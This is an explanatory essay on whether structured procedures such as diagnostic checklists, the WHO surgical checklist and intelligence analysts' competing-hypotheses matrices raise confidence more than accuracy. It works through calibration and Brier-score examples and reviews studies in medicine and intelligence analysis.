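# Do structured safety procedures raise confidence more than accuracy?

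## What would it mean for a procedure to raise confidence more than accuracy?

A structured procedure is a fixed, written way of reaching or checking a judgement. Examples include a pilot's checklist, the scoring rubric for a job interview, the matrix an intelligence analyst uses to compare evidence with hypotheses, a factory's annual safety audit, and the template an engineer fills in to argue that a railway signal is safe. People adopt such procedures hoping to make fewer mistakes. A procedure can also make people more confident in the result, whether they used it themselves or only heard that someone else did. If their confidence rises more than accuracy does, they end up with a worse idea of how reliable the result is, even if the procedure made it somewhat more accurate. Companies that build advanced AI models now rely on such procedures, though most of the evidence about their effects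 comes from older fields such as medicine and engineering.

Suppose a reviewer decides whether software changes are safe to release and says how sure she is of each verdict. Her employer then introduces a twenty-item checklist. She works through it for every change and feels surer of her verdicts. A year later, somebody compares the verdicts with what happened and finds that she has been right exactly as often as before.

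She is invented, and a real case as clean as hers is hard to find. Cwik, Papen and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, came fairly close. They asked 475 German psychotherapists to diagnose three written case descriptions, one each of depression, generalised anxiety and borderline personality disorder, and gave about half of them checklists of symptoms. The therapists with checklists rated their diagnoses as more reliable in all three cases. Some of that confidence they had earned, because they added fewer false extra diagnoses, and in the anxiety and borderline cases they chose the wrong disorder less often. On the depression case, however, they were much likelier to conclude that the patient had no disorder at all, although the description was of a severe episode. (More than 40% of the therapists who began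 the survey did not finish it. The two groups then differed in age and experience, and the researchers had to correct for this by weighting.)

The data cannot show whether the checklists made these therapists overconfident, because that would require measuring confidence and accuracy on the same scale. The therapists rated their confidence from 0 ("insufficient information") to 100 ("very reliable"), and a rating of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of being right.

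### The measures

Confidence is the probability or rating that a person gives to a judgement being right. Accuracy is the share of judgements that are right or, for estimates such as a cost or a date, their closeness to the truth. When confidence is a probability, the two can be subtracted:

overconfidence = mean confidence − share of judgements that are right

A negative result means underconfidence. Moore and Healy reviewed the psychological literature and found three distinct definitions of overconfidence. The closest to the formula above is what they call overestimation, as when a student believes that five of his ten quiz answers are right but only three are.

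For a procedure, what counts is the change:

change in overconfidence = rise in confidence caused by the procedure − rise in accuracy caused by the procedure

The word "caused" matters here, since people may grow surer or better with practice alone.

Overconfidence is an average, so it can hide differences between confidence levels. Calibration is a finer measure of how closely stated probabilities match how often the judgements prove right. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed a forecasting tournament in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, which is decent calibration, but forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time.

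Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right judgements than to wrong ones. A person can be well calibrated without it. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow the example of a doctor who tells every expectant mother that there is a 50% chance of a boy. About half the babies are boys, so the doctor's calibration is perfect, but the forecasts are useless. Studies differ in whether they measure how well a judge separates outcomes or how well the judge separates right judgements from wrong ones, which makes their figures hard to compare. Suppose another doctor says "75% a boy" to some mothers and "25% a boy" to others, and is right three times in four. These forecasts separate boys from girls, but the doctor is always 75% sure of being right, so the confidence doesn't distinguish right forecasts from wrong ones. For a safety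 reviewer, distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones is often more useful, because it shows which verdicts need another look.

The Brier score combines all this in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of each judgement and the outcome (1 if the judgement proved right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, whatever happens. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he added up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2. The version above, commonly used for yes-or-no questions, is half of that.

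Why exaggeration does not pay is easiest to see when a person holds every judgement at the same confidence *c* and a share *a* of them are right. The score then works out as

Brier score = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The left-hand term is a penalty for the gap between confidence and accuracy, and it is zero when the two are equal. The right-hand term depends only on accuracy and shrinks as accuracy rises from one half to one.

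### A worked example

The checklist could make the software reviewer slightly more accurate and still increase her overconfidence. Before using it, she might be 70% confident in every verdict and right about 65% of them. Afterwards, she might be 85% confident in every verdict and right about 68%. Her confidence would have risen by 15 points and her accuracy by 3, so her overconfidence would have grown from 5 points to 17.

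Her Brier score before the checklist is 0.05² + 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.230. Afterwards it is 0.17² + 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.247. Her score gets worse even though she is right more often, because the gain in accuracy lowers it by about 0.010 and the extra overconfidence raises it by about 0.026. It is now barely better than the 0.25 she would get by answering "fifty-fifty" to everything.

Not every rise in overconfidence worsens her score this much. Had her confidence risen only to 79%, her overconfidence would still have more than doubled, to 11 points, but her score would have been very slightly better than at the start. Her score can also improve through discrimination, which means being more confident in the verdicts she gets right than in those she gets wrong. Suppose that after the checklist she holds half her verdicts at 95% confidence and is right on 86% of them, and holds the other half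 at 75% and is right on 50%. Her mean confidence is still 85%, her accuracy 68%, and her overconfidence 17 points. But her score is now about 0.22, better than at the start, because her confidence now helps show which verdicts are more likely to be right.

A timid colleague is right 80% of the time but only 60% sure. The checklist raises his confidence to 75% and leaves his accuracy unchanged. If we subtract the change in accuracy from the change in confidence, he has moved 15 points toward overconfidence, more than she did. Yet he is better calibrated than before, because his confidence is now 5 points below his accuracy instead of 20.

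| | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, before | 70% | 65% | 5 points | 0.230 |
| Reviewer, after | 85% | 68% | 17 points | 0.247 |
| Reviewer, after, with better discrimination | 85% | 68% | 17 points | 0.221 |
| Timid colleague, before | 60% | 80% | −20 points | 0.200 |
| Timid colleague, after | 75% | 80% | −5 points | 0.163 |

So a study that reports only that a procedure made people surer has not shown harm. One has to know where they started.

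Psychologists have long observed that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, with the crossover somewhere between 70% and 80% correct. Stone and Opel accidentally made students slightly underconfident on easy questions by showing them graphs of their own past overconfidence and advising them to use extreme probabilities sparingly. On those questions, the students went from 4 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident.

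### Three different claims

The statement that a procedure "raises confidence more than accuracy" can cover three situations, and they call for different responses.

One possibility is that confidence rises while accuracy stays the same, as in the first version of the reviewer example. The procedure may have other benefits, but it does not improve judgement, so nobody should be more confident because of it.

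*Accuracy rises, but confidence rises more.* In this case it usually makes sense to keep the procedure and discount the confidence. Stone and Opel's study is an example, though it tested training rather than a checklist. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little art history and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then heard a half-hour lecture and received a handout of telltale features to consult during a second round. On the easier slides, this group's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 81.1%, while its overconfidence rose from 4 points to 11. A control group that heard no lecture also improved, from 74.8% to 79.4%, and became slightly less overconfident. Relative to the control group, the lecture group gained about 12 points in confidence and less than 3 in accuracy, and the accuracy gain is small enough to be chance. Both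 groups' Brier scores improved, the lecture group's by only slightly more.

The same lecture appears to have worked on the harder slides. By the same subtraction, it raised confidence by about 15 points and accuracy by about 12, and the Brier score improved much more than the control group's. So with the same students, confidence rose roughly in line with accuracy on hard material but not on easy material. This is a reason to be wary of asking whether "checklists" in general cause overconfidence.

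A procedure can make people less accurate while leaving them just as confident or more so. In the depression case in the study by Cwik and colleagues, accuracy appears to fall if one counts only missed diagnoses, but to rise if one counts false extra diagnoses. In most safety work, one kind of error does much more harm than the other, so a single accuracy figure can hide an increase in the more harmful kind.

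The claim that accuracy does not change is the hardest of the three to establish. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, notes that checklists tailored to a particular diagnostic task reduce error in some studies, but the effects are often small or limited to some clinicians. A study needs nearly 4,000 independent judgements in each group to distinguish 65% accuracy from 68% with the usual statistical assurance, but only a few dozen people to detect a 15-point rise in confidence. A small study of a mildly useful checklist will therefore tend to report a rise in confidence but not in accuracy, even if both rose.

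Confidence and accuracy sometimes rise together, so a structured procedure need not raise confidence more than accuracy. Moore and colleagues followed forecasters over three years and found that they were on average 65.4% sure of their predictions and right 63.3% of the time. Their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate as news came in and questions neared their deadlines. An hour of training in probability helped mostly by lowering confidence, while working in teams helped mostly by raising accuracy.

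### What else a procedure is for

A procedure that does not improve judgement may still be worth using. It can make decisions consistent, so that two reviewers of the same software change ask the same questions, though both may still make the same mistake. It can make people accountable, because a written record shows who checked what. It can also prevent slips, which are failures to do something one knows how to do. A nurse who counts the sponges before a surgeon closes the wound makes almost no judgement, but the count is worth doing regardless of its effect on anyone's confidence.

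Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities that organisations carry out in the name of safety from the prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, which may help prevent injury but also has other purposes. According to *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post hostile to their paper, they divide safety work into four kinds: affirming that the organisation values safety, proving safety to outsiders, setting and following rules, and changing the physical environment. Only the last acts on a hazard directly. Even if the argument is only partly right, it raises a difficulty for measurement. If one function of a procedure is to reassure people, a rise in confidence partly shows that the procedure is serving that function, but doesn't show whether the reassurance is deserved.

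### Whose confidence?

The reviewer forms a belief about one software change. Her employer forms a broader belief, that its releases are safe, from completed checklists and without looking at the changes. A customer or regulator who reads that the company reviews every release under a documented procedure forms a belief from even less direct evidence.

A reviewer's confidence can fall while her employer's rises. A checklist may remind her of a risk she had forgotten, but if the form lets her record only that the review was completed, and not her misgivings, her employer will still be reassured. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, gave the name "probative blindness" to cases where safety activities provide unwarranted assurance, which they see both in accident histories and in everyday safety work. Probative value is how far the result of a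 safety activity should change a belief about safety. An audit that would have come out clean whether or not the plant was safe has no probative value, however much work went into it.

The user's confidence is by far the easiest to measure because researchers can simply ask. The therapists, art-history students and forecasters were all reporting on their own judgements. Companies and regulators seldom state probabilities, so researchers have to infer their confidence from actions such as releasing a product or cutting back on inspections. Results from individual users may not hold for organisations and their outside readers.

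Much of the paperwork from AI safety procedures has readers outside the company. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy tying levels of model capability or risk to required safeguards. An evaluation suite is a set of tests the developer runs to find out what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, such as release to the public. The engineer who ran the tests, the executive who approves the release and the legislator who reads the summary may each draw a different degree of confidence from the same result, and the engineer is most likely to know what the tests left out.

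## What do medical checklists do to confidence and accuracy?

Researchers who study diagnosis can give clinicians cases with known answers, then check their diagnoses and ask how sure they are. Few ask about confidence, but those who do come closest to testing directly whether checklists raise confidence more than accuracy. Researchers who study surgical checklists usually count deaths and complications. Their results matter more to patients, but they show only whether a checklist works, not whether the people relying on it trust it too much or too little.

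### Checking a first guess

Cwik and colleagues gave psychotherapists checklists to test a diagnosis they had already chosen. Each therapist read a case description and picked one of twelve diagnoses from a menu. The software showed her the symptoms of that disorder only after she had picked it. She marked each symptom as present or absent and decided whether the patient met the criteria. She could then keep her diagnosis or choose another and go through its checklist.

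The checklist helped therapists avoid wrong diagnoses. In the anxiety case, therapists without it had about five times the odds of choosing a wrong disorder instead of the right one, and about five times the odds of adding a disorder the patient did not have. The ratios were nearly the same in the borderline case. In the depression case, therapists without the checklist had 2.6 times the odds of adding a disorder the patient did not have, but the difference in how often they chose a wrong disorder could easily be due to chance.

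The checklist also seems to have led some therapists away from the correct diagnosis. All seven licensed therapists who tried out the depression case beforehand diagnosed depression. In the study, therapists who used the checklist had about twenty times the odds of concluding that the patient had no disorder, compared with those who didn't. This estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval about 5 to 100). Cwik and colleagues also don't report the underlying percentages, so the increase could be, for example, from 1% to 17% or from 5% to 51%.

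Cwik and colleagues suggest that therapists were cautious when unsure about a single symptom because they could not ask the patient about it. The checklists' wording may also have contributed, since it used keywords from the American diagnostic manual, which these German therapists knew much less well than the international one.

Confidence rose modestly, by roughly a third of a standard deviation in the depression case and two-fifths in the other two. The depression case is the worrying one because therapists became more confident while a serious kind of error became more common. But the average covers everyone who saw the case, so it does not show that the therapists who missed the depression were more confident.

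The study has two further weaknesses. It lost 359 of its 834 respondents, nearly all because they didn't finish the survey. The researchers could correct for known differences between the groups, but not for unmeasured ones, such as patience with forms. The test also favours the checklist, because the "correct" diagnosis is the one that fits the manual's criteria, and the checklist lists those criteria. Given this advantage, it is more surprising that cases of depression were missed, and the other gains are less surprising.

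### When the list leaves out the answer

Other diagnostic checklists suggest possible diagnoses instead of testing them. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested such a list on 90 medical students in Berlin, who each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. For each patient, the students watched a short video, ordered as many of 30 tests as they liked, typed in a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 10 to 100.

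One group did only this. A second group also had to write down and rank the diagnoses they were considering. A third group got the same instruction and a printed list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right answer for three of the six cases. The researchers told these students that the right answer might be missing, and varied which three cases the list covered to balance easy and hard cases.

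The last column below treats the confidence ratings as percentages. That is a simplification, because the students were not asked for probabilities.

| | Share right | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list, no instruction | 49% | 59 | 10 points |
| Instruction to write down alternatives | 53% | 65 | 12 points |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 25 points |
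| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | −2 points |

When the list contained the answer, the students' accuracy rose by 26 points and their confidence by about 14, so their overconfidence disappeared. When the list did not contain the answer, they became more confident without becoming more accurate. Their confidence rose by 9 points, a statistically significant increase, while their accuracy fell by 6, which could be due to chance.

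Their confidence was nearly the same whether or not the list contained the answer, so the list greatly increased overconfidence on the cases where the answer was missing. The averages across all six cases hide this increase, because the list raised confidence by about 11 points and accuracy by about 10.

The effect of such a list therefore depends on how often it is complete. If the averages in the table held whatever share of cases the list covered, a list that covered more than about a fifth of cases would make students more accurate than having no list, but it would add to their overconfidence until it covered about 55%. The exact thresholds mean little because so few students took part. Hospitals cannot avoid the problem by writing longer lists because, as Kämmer and colleagues point out, no practical list can include every relevant diagnosis.

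The second group, which had instruction but no list, was 6 points more confident than the group that had neither. That difference could be due to chance, and so could the second group's 4-point gain in accuracy. If the difference in confidence is real, some of the extra confidence among students who had the list came from going through a procedure at all, and the rest came from the list.

Kämmer and colleagues also measured discrimination by subtracting each student's average confidence in wrong diagnoses from their average confidence in right ones. The gap was 11 points with no list or instruction, 17 with the instruction, 10 with a list that lacked the correct diagnosis, and 3 with a list that included it. These differences may well be due to chance, since each student made at most six diagnoses, and they don't suggest that the list helped students tell which of their diagnoses were right.

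### Thinking again

A structured procedure can also ask people to argue against their own conclusions, which one might expect to lower their confidence. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) tried this with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and had 30 seconds to diagnose each one. The reflection group then spent three and a half minutes on a written exercise. They listed the features that supported their diagnosis and those that counted against it, then named two alternatives and did the same for each. The other students spent that time on a word puzzle. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence in it.

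The students who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right, and the others got 38.4%. The reflection group was also more confident (64% against 59%) and less overconfident (15 points against 20), but neither of these differences was statistically significant. On these figures, the structured procedure raised accuracy more than confidence.

The gain in accuracy is probably smaller than it looks. The reflection group was already ahead of the puzzle group before the exercise, with 46.0% of first diagnoses right against 40.5%. From first to final diagnosis, the reflection group's accuracy rose by 4 points and the puzzle group's fell by 2, so the effect of reflection is nearer 6 points than 11. The difference at the start is not surprising, because the researchers assigned whole classes to the two conditions in turn instead of assigning individual students at random.

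The averages also hide a difference between easy and hard photographs. On the six easier ones, the reflecting students were right 77% of the time and 69% confident, so they were slightly underconfident, while the other students were slightly overconfident. On the six harder ones, the reflecting students were right 23% of the time and 59% confident. The puzzle group was just as overconfident on those, by about 35 points. Listing the evidence against a diagnosis evidently gives little help to students who don't know enough to recognise that evidence.

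Stone and Opel found nearly the opposite pattern in an art-history lecture, where confidence exceeded accuracy on the easier slides. Difficulty clearly matters in both studies, but their results differ on where a procedure is most likely to cause overconfidence.

Fewer such tests have involved working professionals. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), 14 radiographers read five sets of bone and joint X-rays with help from an AI system, which marked the areas it had focused on. They then reread the same sets with the same AI help and a checklist meant partly to stop them from simply agreeing with the AI. Their accuracy fell from 73% to 67% and their mean confidence rose from 67% to 68%, but neither change was statistically significant.

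None of the radiographers did better with the checklist. Three did worse and also became less confident, perhaps because the checklist made them doubt correct answers. The other eleven scored the same as before, but their average confidence rose from 68% to 73%. This is only weak evidence, because the study had so few people and cases. No group read the images twice without a checklist, so a second look alone might have had the same effect. The test also could not show whether the checklist helps people resist bad advice from an AI, because the researchers used only images that the AI had diagnosed correctly.

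### How much accuracy is there to gain?

These four studies are small or flawed, and a larger literature measures only accuracy. In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 29 controlled experiments on checklists and similar diagnostic aids, with 2,732 participants in total. They excluded three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand and estimated an average improvement in accuracy of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

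An effect of that size means that the average person using a tool does better than about 58% of people without one. Among the Brazilian students, the gain would have been less than three percentage points. Staal and colleagues call the improvement small but clinically important, which is fair when doctors make so many diagnoses. But even a small rise in confidence could exceed three points. In Kämmer's experiment, the list raised confidence by 9 points even when it did not help. If tools commonly have that effect, most diagnostic checklists make their users both slightly more accurate and more overconfident. The pooled figure cannot confirm this because it does not measure confidence.

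The average also covers very different tools. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) collected 25 published checklists and found tests of their effect on diagnosis for only 14. Seven improved diagnosis, six did not and one had mixed results.

Checklists that told clinicians to do something, such as measure particular intervals on a heart tracing, reduced errors in five of seven cases. Checklists that targeted clinicians' thinking, for instance by telling them to pause and consider their biases, reduced errors in four of ten. Some checklists fall into both groups, and the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

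However, tests of purely general advice point the same way. Kämmer's students gained little or nothing from the bare instruction to consider alternatives. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of "SLOW", a mnemonic set of prompts that asked doctors to stop and question their first diagnosis. The trial showed no difference in diagnostic accuracy, as *Diagnostic Reboot*, a later proposal for improving diagnosis, acknowledges.

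### The surgical checklist

The best-known medical checklist is used in operating theatres and has little to do with diagnosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed the 19-item list in 2008. The team stops to confirm the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, known allergies, antibiotics and the count of needles and sponges.

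In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and the United States. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the change with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

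Those gains are very large for a one-page checklist, and there are reasons for caution. The study had no comparison hospitals, so its results could include the effects of anything else that improved during the year. The researchers also told each hospital about its weaknesses and trained its staff. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, but the fall was statistically significant at only three.

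Later studies had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 of them. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that counted them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 studies and rose in one. None of the 13 studies of mortality in rich countries found a significant fall, but three of the four in developing countries did. Only four of the 25 studies used other hospitals or other patients from the same period as a comparison.

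Two of the studies were randomised trials. In the first, at a hospital in India, 10% of patients died without the checklist and 5.7% died with it, but the overall complication rate did not differ significantly. In the second, two hospitals in Norway introduced the checklist to one surgical specialty after another in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but that could have been chance. The Norwegian researchers left out about a quarter of the operations that should have used the checklist, because the teams had not complied with it. Teams may skip a checklist when an operation is rushed or going badly, so leaving out those operations could make the checklist look more effective than it is.

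Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) reached a much more favourable verdict in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. They report that complications fell in nine out of ten studies and deaths in 12 out of 13. They appear to have counted any fall, whereas de Jager and colleagues counted only statistically significant ones. Their count of deaths is also hard to match to their own table, which reports complications but not deaths for one of the 13 studies, from Iran.

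### Ontario and Scotland

Two large studies of whole health systems seem to contradict each other. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was significant. According to de Jager and colleagues, results improved significantly at six of the hospitals, worsened significantly at three and did not change significantly at the other 92.

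Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety programme. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, analysed 6.8 million hospital admissions that involved an operation. Mortality was 0.76% in 2000 and barely changed until the programme began. It then fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year for three years, and more slowly after that, to reach 0.46% in 2014. If the earlier trend had continued, mortality that year would have been about 0.72%. Mortality did not improve in the same way among patients in the same hospitals who had no operation, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation.

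Still, Ramsay and colleagues cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme, which trained staff, held national meetings and displayed each theatre's record of checklist use on its walls. Three of the researchers, Alex Haynes, Stuart Lipsitz and Atul Gawande, had also worked on the original eight-hospital study. This overlap matters less because the figures come from national records, but an independent replication would be useful.

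The two results conflict less than they seem to. Mortality in Ontario fell by 0.06 percentage points within months, at least as fast as in Scotland, though three months of data were too few to rule out chance. By a rough calculation from the number of operations, the Ontario figures are consistent with anything from no change to a fall of about 17%. The checklist may still have reduced deaths, but not by anything close to the half that Haynes and colleagues had reported, at least in the first few months in a rich health system.

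Patients in such systems may have had less to gain. Before the eight-hospital study, all four hospitals in rich countries routinely gave preventive antibiotics in the operating theatre, but only one of the four in poorer countries did. A reminder to give antibiotics cannot help much where staff already give them. De Jager and colleagues mention this explanation but call it speculative.

### Ticked boxes and completed steps

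Another possible explanation for Ontario's results is that staff filled in the form without carrying out the steps on it. Healthy Debate (2015), a Canadian health policy site, noted that hospitals there reported complying with the checklist in 92% to 100% of cases. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

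Some evidence supports his doubt. De Jager and colleagues warn that administrative records may show higher compliance than observers find, and that a ticked box does not prove that anyone did the step. The eight-hospital study by Haynes and colleagues gives an idea of how large the gap could be. It tracked six safety steps, including checking the patient's airway, giving antibiotics within the hour before the first cut and counting the sponges. Before the checklist, 34.2% of patients received all six steps. Afterwards, 56.7% did, which was a large improvement but still left more than four in ten patients without at least one step. The hospitals had volunteered, and they had trained staff and a full-time data collector on site.

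The figures from Ontario and from the eight hospitals measure different things, since a team can complete a checklist properly and still give the antibiotics too late. Observers do not always find poor compliance. In an American study that Qaiser and colleagues include, observers saw teams complete 97% of the checklist's sections, though in only 73 operations and after three training sessions.

Completion records can be informative. In a British study of 6,714 patients in the review by de Jager and colleagues, 11.2% of patients had complications when the team had completed the checklist and 16.9% when it had not. Some of that difference probably reflects which operations get a complete checklist, since emergencies leave less time for forms. But managers can learn from completion rates only if the rates vary. When every hospital in a province reports between 92% and 100%, a minister cannot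 use the figures to tell hospitals where teams use the checklist from those where somebody fills it in afterwards. A minister who felt reassured by these figures would have gained confidence from very little evidence.

Uncertainty about compliance also makes it hard to show that the checklist doesn't work. Supporters can credit it if deaths fall and blame poor implementation if they don't. Ramsay and colleagues contrast a voluntary programme in South Carolina, where mortality fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed it, with Ontario, where hospitals had a mandate but little training or support. Implementation is a plausible explanation, but hospitals that complete a voluntary programme are likely to differ from those that don't, and the Scottish researchers did not assess how well teams used the checklist. A fair test would have to observe how teams use the checklist in the same operations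 whose outcomes it measures.

Data on deaths and complications cannot show whether the surgical checklist makes staff too confident. De Jager and colleagues suggest that it could become a box-ticking routine and give staff a "false sense of security". This concern is reasonable, but the studies in their review measured patient outcomes. Testing it would require asking surgical teams how likely they think a missed step or a complication is, with and without the checklist, and comparing their estimates with how often each occurs.

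### Preventing omissions and guiding judgements

The surgical checklist deals mostly with slips. For example, everyone in the room knows that the patient needs a working pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen in the blood, but they might forget to attach it. A checklist can specify the right action before the patient arrives, and a nurse can see whether the oximeter is on and fix the problem by attaching it. But the surgeon must also tell the team about critical or unexpected steps, which takes judgement and candour.

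A diagnostic checklist can remind a doctor of possibilities and symptoms, but she still has to weigh them to work out what is wrong with the patient. So it may prevent one kind of omission, failing to think of the right disease, without making her any better at choosing between the diseases she has thought of.

In the Berlin experiment, Kämmer and colleagues recorded which diagnoses the students wrote down along the way, so their data can roughly separate thinking of the right disease from choosing it. Without a printed list, students who had to write down alternatives included the right diagnosis in 69% of cases and finally chose it in 53%, or about 77% of the time once they had thought of it. When the printed list contained the answer, they wrote it down in 89% of cases and chose it in 75%, or about 84% of the time once they had thought of it. About two-thirds of the gain in accuracy therefore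 came from thinking of the right disease more often, and the rest from choosing better.

When the printed list lacked the answer, students still thought of it 66% of the time, almost as often as without a list. But when they had thought of it, they chose it only about 65% of the time. Some seem to have abandoned a right answer they had already written down because of the list's 17 wrong suggestions. The difference is small enough to be chance, but this kind of switching would explain how a memory aid could make judgement worse.

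The two kinds of checklist can lead to misplaced confidence in different ways. A surgical team that has completed the sponge count has good reason to be surer that no sponge is left in the patient. Its confidence is misplaced mainly when somebody ticks the box without counting, which an observer in the room could catch. The psychotherapists who missed a severe depression had to answer every question before they could continue in the software, so an inspector checking their compliance would have found every form complete.

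## Do structured methods make intelligence analysts and forecasters more accurate?

Intelligence agencies turned to structured methods after US agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That judgment relied partly on an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. In 2004 the US Congress passed a law requiring analysts to use "structured analytic techniques", and other Western countries made similar reforms.

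The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the most widely taught of these techniques. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and reading everything as support for it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the text that sets out the method, calls it "surprisingly effective" and "proven". Researchers have since tested those claims, but most have looked at accuracy, bias or logical consistency, and few have looked directly at confidence.

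### How the matrix works

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) set out all eight steps of ACH in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. The analyst first lists every explanation she can think of, worded so that only one can be true, and then the relevant evidence. She draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. She works along each row, marking the evidence as consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant to it. She deletes rows that don't help tell the hypotheses apart.

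She then adds up the inconsistencies in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is the most likely, however much evidence supports the others. In the last three steps, she checks whether her conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, reports the conclusion, and lists future events that would count for or against it.

The matrix below uses figures from an experiment by Dhami and colleagues. A captured man belongs to one of two invented tribes, the Acanda or the Dengo. The matrix marks a fact about him as inconsistent with a tribe if it is true of fewer than half of that tribe's members.

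| Fact about the man | True of Acanda | True of Dengo | Acanda hypothesis | Dengo hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% | consistent | inconsistent |
| Wears traditional clothing | 75% | 40% | consistent | inconsistent |
| Has no political affiliation | 25% | 75% | inconsistent | consistent |
| Inconsistencies | | | 1 | 2 |

The man is probably Acanda under the ACH rule. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, can give a different answer. It takes the odds that he is Acanda before any evidence and multiplies them by how many times more common each fact is among the Acanda than in the other tribe. Speaking Zimban is three times as common among the Acanda, traditional clothing is 1.875 times as common, and having no political affiliation is a third as common. Together, the three facts multiply the odds that he is Acanda by 1.875. If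 the tribes were equally large, he would have a 65% chance of being Acanda.

But in the experiment there are nine Dengo for every Acanda, so the odds that he is Acanda are 1.875 to 9, a chance of only 17%. ACH has no step for taking the starting odds into account, so the matrix looks the same whether the Acanda are half the population or a tiny minority. The analyst could add the tribes' sizes as another row, but that would add only one inconsistency to the Acanda column and produce a tie.

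Counting also leaves out the strength of the evidence. A hypothesis with a lot of strong support and one strong objection can rank below a hypothesis that hardly any evidence bears on.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The full task in the experiment had four tribes and 12 facts about the man. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. If the facts are independent, Bayes' theorem gives the Conda a 46% chance, the Dengo 31%, the Bango 15% and the Acanda 8%. If an analyst applied the rule from the small matrix to all 12 facts, and counted a fact twice when it was true of no more than 10% of a tribe, the most likely tribe, the Conda, would tie with the least likely, the Acanda, and with the Bango at seven points each. The Dengo, the second most likely, would come last with nine.

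Dhami and colleagues gave this task to 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it. The others worked as they liked and took the course afterwards. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

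Only three of the analysts using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the others. Twenty of the 25 ended up with at least two tribes tied.

Most of the trained analysts did not follow the method exactly. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The result therefore applies to ACH as newly trained analysts use it, not as Heuer designed it. In the other group, 16 analysts drew a matrix of their own accord. The experiment thus compared a prescribed structure with whatever structure analysts chose for themselves, so it cannot show that structure in general is useless.

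The analysts stated a probability for each tribe, but nobody asked them how sure they were of their final answer. A companion paper analysed these probabilities. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, summarise its finding that the analysts using ACH were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Coherent judgments obey the rules of probability. Since the man belongs to exactly one tribe, the four probabilities should add up to 100%. On average they added up to 154% without ACH and 177% with it. The average error, measured against the Bayesian answer for each tribe, was 21 points without ACH and 26 with it. Each of these differences could be due to chance.

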